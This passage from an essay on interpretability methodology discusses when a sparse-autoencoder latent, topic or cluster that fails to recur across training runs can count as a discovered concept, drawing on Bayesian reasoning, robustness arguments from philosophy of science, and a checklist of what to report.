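Agreement between runs is evidence about the data only if the runs could have disagreed. Suppose a latent that reflects real structure has a 90% chance of recurring in another run, and an accidental one has a 10% chance. Finding a latent again then multiplies the odds that it is real by nine. If both runs start from the same decoder vectors and training barely changes them, both probabilities are close to 100%, and finding the latent again leaves the odds almost unchanged.

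This is why Brzozowski and Chung ask for stabilisation as well as stability at the end of training. SAEs that share a starting dictionary but see the data in a different order can still diverge, so their agreement shows that the order matters little. Another starting dictionary might still lead to different latents.

Runs with different starting points can agree for reasons unrelated to the data. Suppose we change k-means to prefer a vertical cut whenever two cuts are about equally good. Every run on a round cloud of points will then end with nearly the same two halves, although the cloud has no groups. A weight penalty or an ordering rule could have a similar effect on an SAE. To test for this, the same penalty or rule should also be used on SAEs trained on a network with random weights. If agreement rises as much there as on the trained network, the penalty or rule is probably the cause.

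Selection can also inflate agreement. When a pooled dictionary is built from only a few SAEs, some latents are selected because they happened to appear in most of them, so their estimated recurrence rates are too high. Measuring recurrence in new SAEs trained from other seeds would give less biased estimates. Building a second pooled dictionary from the new SAEs would also test the whole procedure, much as Rieger and colleagues compared prototypes from separate batches.

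A shared start can still be useful to a team that retrains an SAE every month and wants the latents to keep their positions and names. Starting from the previous dictionary is a reasonable way to do that, but the resulting agreement is not a reason to believe in the latents.

### What goes missing when unstable components are dropped

Dropping the components that don't recur is an easy way to raise agreement. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, latents had an average recurrence rate of 0.75, and 10% were unstable. Deleting the unstable latents would raise the average to about 0.83 without improving the others.

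The deleted components may include important ones. The run that produced the terrorism topic in the *USA Today* articles was one of the least typical, so the prototype method would not have chosen that run. Most other runs must have spread the topic's words over several topics. The articles begin in June 2016, the month of the Orlando nightclub shooting, so someone studying that year's news would probably want the topic.

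SAEs have similar cases, such as the latent for Supreme Court citations that Paulo and Belrose found in one SAE but not in its counterpart. If a latent appears in 20% of runs, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten SAEs contains it, but only a 3% chance that it survives a filter that keeps latents found in at least five of the ten.

The losses fall mostly on rare concepts, because latents that are active less often also tend to recur less. This matters little for summarising what a network usually does, since unstable latents add little to the reconstruction on average. It matters more for finding hidden biases, which Choi and colleagues list as a use of SAEs, because a bias may affect only a few inputs. Jedryszek and Crook likewise say that the many collapsed latents limit the use of weight regularisation where a dictionary has to cover everything.

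Tuning an SAE for agreement alone can also make it too small or too sparse, much as the most stable topic models often have too few topics. Stability comparisons should therefore hold reconstruction roughly constant and report how many distinct live components remain.

The pooled dictionary can be used without deleting any latents. Its second step lists the distinct latents from all the runs, and its third step gives each one a recurrence rate. One can keep the whole list and use the most reproducible latents for work that needs a compact dictionary. The full list is much longer, however, and many of its latents have appeared only once.

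## Deciding whether a component that does not recur counts as discovered

Pooling the latents from several sparse autoencoder runs leaves many that appeared in only one run, and topic models and clusterings produce similar one-off components. Whether such a component counts as a discovery depends on how likely a real concept was to recur and on what other evidence there is about the component.

### The argument for rejecting it

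The case against counting the component is short:

1. A discovered concept exists independently of the procedure that found it.
2. Whatever exists independently of a procedure returns when someone repeats the procedure.
3. This component did not return.
4. So it does not stand for a discovered concept.

If the first three statements are true, the conclusion follows. The reasoning is familiar from laboratory science, where a result loses credibility when other laboratories cannot reproduce it. It is also easy to apply, because you can see that a component is missing without understanding it.

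### Concepts that depend on the aim

Most people would not say they had discovered a concept if their software had made it up. But a concept cannot be independent of every choice the user makes. When the user chose a smaller number of topics for the *Guardian* articles, the model found a single topic on culture. With a larger number, it found separate topics on books, fashion and music. The user's choice determined which topics appeared, but the articles about books existed either way.

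Hennig's *What are the true clusters?* (2015) distinguishes two aims of clustering. A *realist* aim is to find structure outside the researcher's control, such as biological species. A *constructive* aim is to divide the data for a practical purpose, such as marketing. The argument against components that do not recur applies only to realist aims. A shop can use customer segments that would have come out differently in another sample, as long as it doesn't claim that its customers naturally fall into those groups.

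Even when researchers want to find real groups, the data alone can't determine which groups are real. Marx defined social classes by who owns the means of production, while others use occupation, education, wealth or patterns of contact, so the classes a clustering can find depend largely on which variables the researcher includes. Biologists often define a species by interbreeding but usually have data on genes or visible traits instead, and these data can contain clusters at several levels, from subspecies to families. Hennig concludes that researchers should state their *cluster concept*, meaning what they count as a cluster in a given study, before they ask whether a method found the true clusters.

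This weakens the first statement but does not refute it, because once a researcher has defined a cluster, a topic or a feature, the choice of seed does not affect whether the data contain one.

### Real concepts that do not return

The second statement, that real things return, is much harder to defend. Suppose a biologist's trap catches one beetle of an unknown species, then none over the next eight nights. The species may still exist, because it could be rare and the trap may catch only a few of the beetles around it. The eight empty nights would be much stronger evidence that it didn't exist if the trap normally caught every species in the area.

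An SAE with too few latents can miss a real concept in most runs. Suppose a network represents 200 equally rare concepts, and more common concepts take up all but ten of the SAE's latents. If chance decides which ten rare concepts get a latent, each has a 5% probability of getting one in any run. All ten latents stand for real concepts, yet each concept has a 66% chance of being absent from all of eight further runs. Rejecting components that do not recur would therefore discard about two thirds of these correct components.

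Real networks may be more crowded than this. To study rare concepts, Song and colleagues generated data from 400,000 true directions with very unequal frequencies and trained an SAE with 1,000 latents. Even if every latent had captured a different direction perfectly, 99.75% of the directions would have had no latent. The SAE learned the rarest directions differently in each run or not at all.

Two runs can also find different axes for the same plane, so that the plane recurs although neither axis does. And a concept that shapes one dataset may have no detectable effect on another. Hennig gives the example of sex, which is a meaningful category but may make no significant difference to the answers in an attitude survey. A cluster of women found in medical data could easily fail to recur in the survey data.

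We can defend the claim that a real concept recurs if we state it as a probability, which depends on how rare the concept is and how much room the method has for it. A missing match then lowers our confidence in the component by an amount we can estimate, but does not refute it.

### What it takes to say that a component did not return

The third statement depends on the matching rule and the number of reruns. The concept may also return in a component that the rule doesn't match, as the storm topic did.

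A more direct test is to collect the documents, points or tokens on which the component is most active and check whether any component in the other run, or any small group of them, separates these items from the rest. The search should use one half of the items and the test the other half, because some group among thousands of latents will fit any set of items by luck. If a group passes, the other run also found the concept, even though the component didn't recur. For the Supreme Court latent that Paulo and Belrose found, this test would be more informative than training with another seed.

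### How much a missing match should lower confidence

An example with invented numbers shows how the update works. Suppose a component is equally likely to stand for a real concept or to be an *artefact*, a product of the method that reflects nothing in the data. Of the real concepts, 70% are easy and recur in each new run with probability 0.95. The other 30% are hard and recur with probability 0.1. Artefacts recur with probability 0.02. After n reruns without a match, the probability that the component is real is

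P(real) = R / (R + A), with R = 0.7 × 0.05^n + 0.3 × 0.9^n and A = 0.98^n

For two reruns, R is 0.245 and A is 0.960, which gives 0.20. The last column of the table assumes that every real concept is of the hard kind.

| Reruns without a match | P(real), easy and hard concepts | P(real), only hard concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
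| 20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The first rerun provides most of the evidence, because one miss almost rules out an easy concept and further misses are expected if the concept is hard. Treating the eight misses as independent, each with the 30.5% average probability of a miss for a real concept, would wrongly put the chance that the component is real below 0.01%.

The last column applies if there was already reason to expect a hard concept, for example because the latent is active on very few tokens. After eight misses, the probability is then about a third, which is too high to dismiss the component but not high enough to report it as discovered.

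A few matches can greatly change the probability that a latent is a real concept. With easy and hard concepts mixed, that probability is 0.45 after one match in eight reruns and 0.82 after two, although a latent that recurs in two runs out of eight would fail most stability filters. These figures depend heavily on how often artefacts recur. If artefacts recurred as often as hard concepts, at a rate of 0.1, the probability after two matches would be only 0.23. Reruns on a network with random weights help to estimate the artefact rate, so they are useful for interpreting rare matches as well as for judging the whole dictionary.

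### Agreement between different methods

A component that recurs every time can still be wrong. Magsarjav and colleagues found that LDA's topics agreed with each other more than with the true ones, and k-means splits a single elongated cloud of points in the same place in every large sample. Philosophers of science have a stricter idea of agreement, called *robustness*.

Wimsatt (1994), in *The Ontology of Complex Systems*, calls a thing robust if people can detect, measure, derive or produce it in a variety of independent ways, and he proposes robustness as a criterion for treating it as real. If three independent checks are each wrong 20% of the time, all three are wrong only 0.8% of the time. Adding checks never brings this probability to zero, and he doesn't claim certainty. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, traces the practice of using several methods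 to "triangulate" on one phenomenon back to Aristotle.

In the standard example, the physicist Jean Perrin estimated Avogadro's number (the number of particles in a fixed amount of a substance) in several ways and argued from the agreement of the estimates that atoms exist. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* quotes the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who said such agreement "would be miraculous" if matter were not made of atoms and molecules.

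Agreement between seeds is a weak form of robustness, because the loss, the data and usually the network stay the same. Wimsatt warns of *pseudo-robustness*, where checks look separate but share a hidden dependence or vary too little. In his example, designers of newer intelligence tests chose questions partly by how well they agreed with older tests, so agreement between the tests was not independent support, even when their questions were entirely different. Agreement between the archetypal SAEs that shared a starting dictionary was not independent support either.

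Another of his cases is closer to that of SAEs. Electron microscopes showed a structure in bacteria, the mesosome, which biologists took for a new part of the cell. It appeared under a variety of preparation methods, but its size and number varied with the preparation in ways that made no sense for a part of a cell. By the mid-1980s, researchers largely knew how to produce or avoid it. Most biologists now regard it as a fold in the cell membrane caused by the preparation. Feature absorption suggests a comparable test. A latent for "starts with L" that leaves out *lion* might return under many seeds, but if the omission appears and disappears as the SAE's width and sparsity change, it reflects those settings rather than a category that the network uses.

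A latent that turns up under only one seed may still be robust if it can be detected by other means, such as its effect on the network's output and its agreement with labels people assigned by hand. These means differ from one another far more than two seeds do.

In *Seeing Things* (2014), Robert Hudson argues that scientists don't rely much on robustness and don't need to. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, his main complaint is that the notion of independence "lacks clarity". He recommends using the single most reliable method available, and *targeted testing*, or looking for evidence that can decide between specific rival hypotheses.

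The reviewer is largely unconvinced. Suppose a small randomised trial shows that a drug lowers the risk of death by 2%, while ten large case-control studies, a less reliable design, show that it raises the risk by 1%. It would be foolish to ignore the ten studies just because the trial used a better method. The reviewer concludes that robustness is useful but fallible, which seems right for components too.

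The dispute over independence bears on reruns. The philosopher Elliott Sober treats two witnesses as independent if, once we know whether a claim is true, hearing one tells us nothing more about what the other will say. Hudson objects that a witness would then be independent of itself. The reviewer replies that it would not, because once we have heard a report, we know what its repetition will say. By Sober's definition, then, a rerun with the same seed is not independent of the first run, because it only repeats the same result.

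Different seeds provide better evidence than that, but in the example above they fail Sober's condition. If the concept is real, the first rerun has a 31% chance of missing it. After one miss, the chance that the next rerun also misses it rises to 80%, because the concept is now probably a hard one. We will therefore often learn more by spending the remaining compute on a different kind of evidence than on another seed. Hudson's targeted testing is a good approach here, such as copying the missing latent into a new SAE and comparing the losses.

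### Recurrence as a standard

Song and colleagues want agreement between runs reported alongside reconstruction and sparsity. They consider this most important for comparisons of SAE designs and for SAEs that many projects will share. For a one-off study of a network, they accept that longer training may be a better use of compute, but they think the missing measurement should then count as a limitation. They also see value in exploring a single run, but they think claims about causes or safety need more, because an analysis of how latents work together is hard to verify if the latents change with the seed.

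This is milder than rejecting every component that does not recur, which would remove many rare concepts. Song and colleagues themselves warn that latents for minority groups, languages with little text or infrequent behaviours may recur less often, so analysts may overlook them.

They also say that consistency is no substitute for *faithfulness*, meaning that an explanation reflects what the network does. A dictionary can be nearly identical in every run and still lead people to plausible but false explanations. Stability is likewise only one of 13 characteristics that Hennig lists as possibly desirable in a clustering, along with large gaps between clusters and agreement with information from outside the data. Some of these conflict. For instance, a cluster that forms one dense, connected region may not keep all its items close together. Discarding every unstable cluster puts stability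 above the other twelve, which may not be what the researcher intended.

Requiring recurrence is sensible for a dictionary that other people will build on. For a single component, recurrence is better treated as evidence, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely a real concept was to recur.

### SAE output as a useful decomposition

Some researchers hoped that SAEs would list every feature in a network. They might then be able to verify, for example, that a model will never lie, which would require a complete list. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a complete list of features. They describe finding features as a search for useful ways to divide the space of activations into categories, which can be divided further.

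On this view, a latent that appears once is not a failure, because nobody claimed that it belonged to a universal list. The evidence for the view is strong about completeness, since so many latents appeared in only one of the nine SAEs.

Calling the whole dictionary a useful decomposition is less helpful for judging a particular latent, because some latents in the same SAEs returned every time and others did not. Judging usefulness also requires a purpose and a test. A latent that filters spam well in one network is useful whether or not it recurs, but a company that retrains its SAE every month would need one that does. Song and colleagues reply to Paulo and Belrose that a decomposition has more scientific value if its components are stable. That is true of any tool that others will reuse, and it doesn't conflict with the claim that the list is incomplete.

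### The subspace as the discovery

If runs keep choosing different axes in the same plane, a researcher can claim to have discovered the plane rather than the axes. The plane still has to recur across runs. The main evidence comes from Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the unstable latents in their GPT-2 SAEs occupied similar regions in every run.

The claim that a subspace recurs is most informative when the subspace is small. Finding the same plane among 768 dimensions in two runs is quite a specific result. The unstable latents together occupied about 500 dimensions, so knowing that a latent lies within them tells us very little about it. A researcher who wants to claim a subspace should therefore start from a small group of latents and compare its span across runs. The counterpart in clustering is a group of patients that every run separates from the rest but subdivides differently.

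The description has to change as well, because a latent's description, such as "words beginning with 'Tor'", won't fit a whole region that other runs divide differently. Researchers have to find out what varies across the region, as they did for the days of the week. Intervention then means removing the whole subspace, because after removing only one latent, the network may still be able to represent the same thing through its neighbours.

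### One sighting that passes its own checks

A component found only once can still count as discovered if it passes tests that don't rely on the method that found it, much as taxonomists can establish a species from a single beetle. Researchers can test whether the component predicts something on new data, whether changing it alters the network's behaviour, and whether it matches something that people measured separately. Passing such a test is evidence only if an artefact would probably have failed it.

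*PhysSAE* shows how to design these checks and how easily they become too lenient. The latents in its equation-solving networks agreed poorly across seeds, so the evidence for any one of them has to come from something other than recurrence. The study computed physical quantities, such as the steepness of a shock front, from exact solutions or a separate numerical solver. For each quantity, it then found the latent with the strongest correlation on held-out points. The highest correlation was 0.95.

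The study properly corrected for picking the best of 512 latents by shuffling each quantity 500 times and recording the best correlation each time. But shuffling turns a smooth quantity into noise, and two smooth patterns usually correlate with each other far better than either does with noise. With 4,000 points, the best of 512 latents would correlate with noise at only about 0.05, so even a correlation of 0.3 would look like overwhelming evidence. Running the same search on an untrained network would be a fairer baseline.

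The held-out points are also not very separate from the training set. They are a random fifth of a dense grid, so nearly every one has close neighbours in the training set with almost the same values. Leaving out a whole region or time period would be a harder test. The reference solutions don't come from the network, but a network that has solved its equation produces nearly the same values, so a latent that tracks the network's output will also match the reference solution.

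The study subtracts a latent's contribution from the network's last hidden layer and records the change in the output. Because the output is a linear function of that layer, the change at each point equals the latent's activation there times a constant, so the map of the effect has the same shape as the map of the activations. The effects were 1.2 to 4.2 times more concentrated than those of components from two standard methods without a comparable sparsity penalty, but this may largely reflect that SAE latents are active in fewer places. Intervening in an earlier layer could produce effects that the activation map doesn't predict, because the later layers would respond to the change.

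The correlations near 0.95 remain good evidence that some latents track physical quantities in these networks. A component seen once can reasonably count as discovered on such evidence, if the claim is limited to what the checks tested. The correlations don't show that a latent is a natural unit, for example, since a latent for "blue square" also tracks "blue" to some extent.

In the earlier example, suppose that 80% of real components pass a check and 10% of artefacts do. Passing then multiplies the odds that a component is real by eight. The probability that a component missing from eight reruns is real rises from 0.13 to 0.55, or from 0.34 to 0.80 if all real concepts are hard. But if 1,600 latents never recur and all are artefacts, about 160 will still pass, so anyone who finds a promising latent this way should test it again on fresh data.

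### Components without a name

The hardest case is a component that doesn't recur and has no human name. Citations of Supreme Court cases clearly exist, so the only doubt about a latent that seems to track them is whether it does, and anyone can check that by collecting citations. With an unnamed component, it is also uncertain whether there is any concept to track.

Its starting probability should usually be lower too, because there are endless ways to divide a dataset and most correspond to nothing of interest. If the probability starts at 0.1 instead of 0.5, eight reruns without a match lower it to below 0.02. The check that raised the named component's probability to 0.55 would then raise this one's to only 0.12.

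Some of the usual remedies also depend on being able to name the concept. Retraining on text that contains a concept more often can test whether it is merely rare, but only if someone knows what to look for. Selecting the texts on which the latent is most active does not require a name, but the selection itself can make the latent recur. Choosing passages by any direction, even an arbitrary one, makes that direction more prominent in the new data, so a new SAE might well learn it. Repeating the procedure with random directions would show how much of the recurrence comes from the selection.

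People can use a component for prediction and intervention without having a name for it. Suppose an unnamed latent in a hospital model improves predictions of deaths at a second hospital beyond what the known variables achieve. Doctors would then have something to explain, even if none of them recognised it. Finding similar structure in separately trained networks would strengthen the case that the latent is a discovery. Unnamed components that predict well are also the most interesting ones for microscope AI, which means learning about the world by studying trained models.

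Until such tests exist, it is reasonable to record an unnamed component seen once as a candidate. Publishing its vectors and the examples that activate it most would let others look for it in their own runs. Wimsatt describes how investigators first posit an object because several means of detection agree, and later use the differences between those means to learn about both the object and the instruments. Such a candidate has not yet reached the first stage.

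### From evidence to claim

The table gives the strongest claim that each combination of evidence supports. When a component recurs, its direction does too, so the subspace's recurrence matters only when the component is missing. For a topic or a cluster, the equivalent of a recurring subspace is the same items reappearing together in a broader component or split among narrower ones.

| Component recurs | Subspace recurs | Passes its own checks | Claim that may be made |
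|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A discovered concept, within the networks and data tested |
| Yes | Yes | No | A reproducible component of this method on these data, with no claim yet about a concept |
| No | Yes | Yes | A discovered subspace, in which this component is one useful direction among several |
| No | Yes | No | A region that the runs share, whose individual components should not be interpreted separately |
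| No | No | Yes | A single-run finding, limited to what the checks showed |
| No | No | No | An output of one run, which neither supports the concept nor rules it out |

A "no" in the third column can mean that the check failed or that nobody ran it, and a failed check should lower confidence more. A stable latent that fails a good intervention test probably doesn't do what its description suggests, while an untested one might.

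The Supreme Court latent had no match in the second SAE, but its description predicted its activations well. This supports the claim that one SAE trained on Pythia-160M has a latent that responds to country names in Supreme Court citations. Claiming that Pythia-160M uses this concept would also require showing that changing the latent alters the network's output on legal text, and that changing other latents that are active there as often and as strongly does not.

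### What to report

For Hennig, clustering becomes scientific through "transparent and open communication" and not by producing a unique answer. For a component that someone presents as discovered, this would mean stating:

- the aim, and what would count as a real cluster, topic or feature in this study;
- the component itself, as its word list, its members or its encoder and decoder vectors, with examples that others can use to look for it;
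- the concept it is supposed to stand for, who or what wrote the description, and how well the description predicts new items;
- the method, the number of components, the data and, for an SAE, the network and layer;
- how many components the researchers looked at before choosing this one;
- how many reruns they made, what changed between them, and whether the runs already agreed before training;
- the matching rule and threshold, the number of reruns with a match, the best similarity in each, and the similarity that chance would produce;
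- how often the component is active;
- for a missing component, what its nearest counterparts are, and whether the subspace or the same items came back;
- each separate check, including those that failed, with its baseline and an explanation of how an artefact would have failed it;
- whether the claim is about the data, one network or one run.
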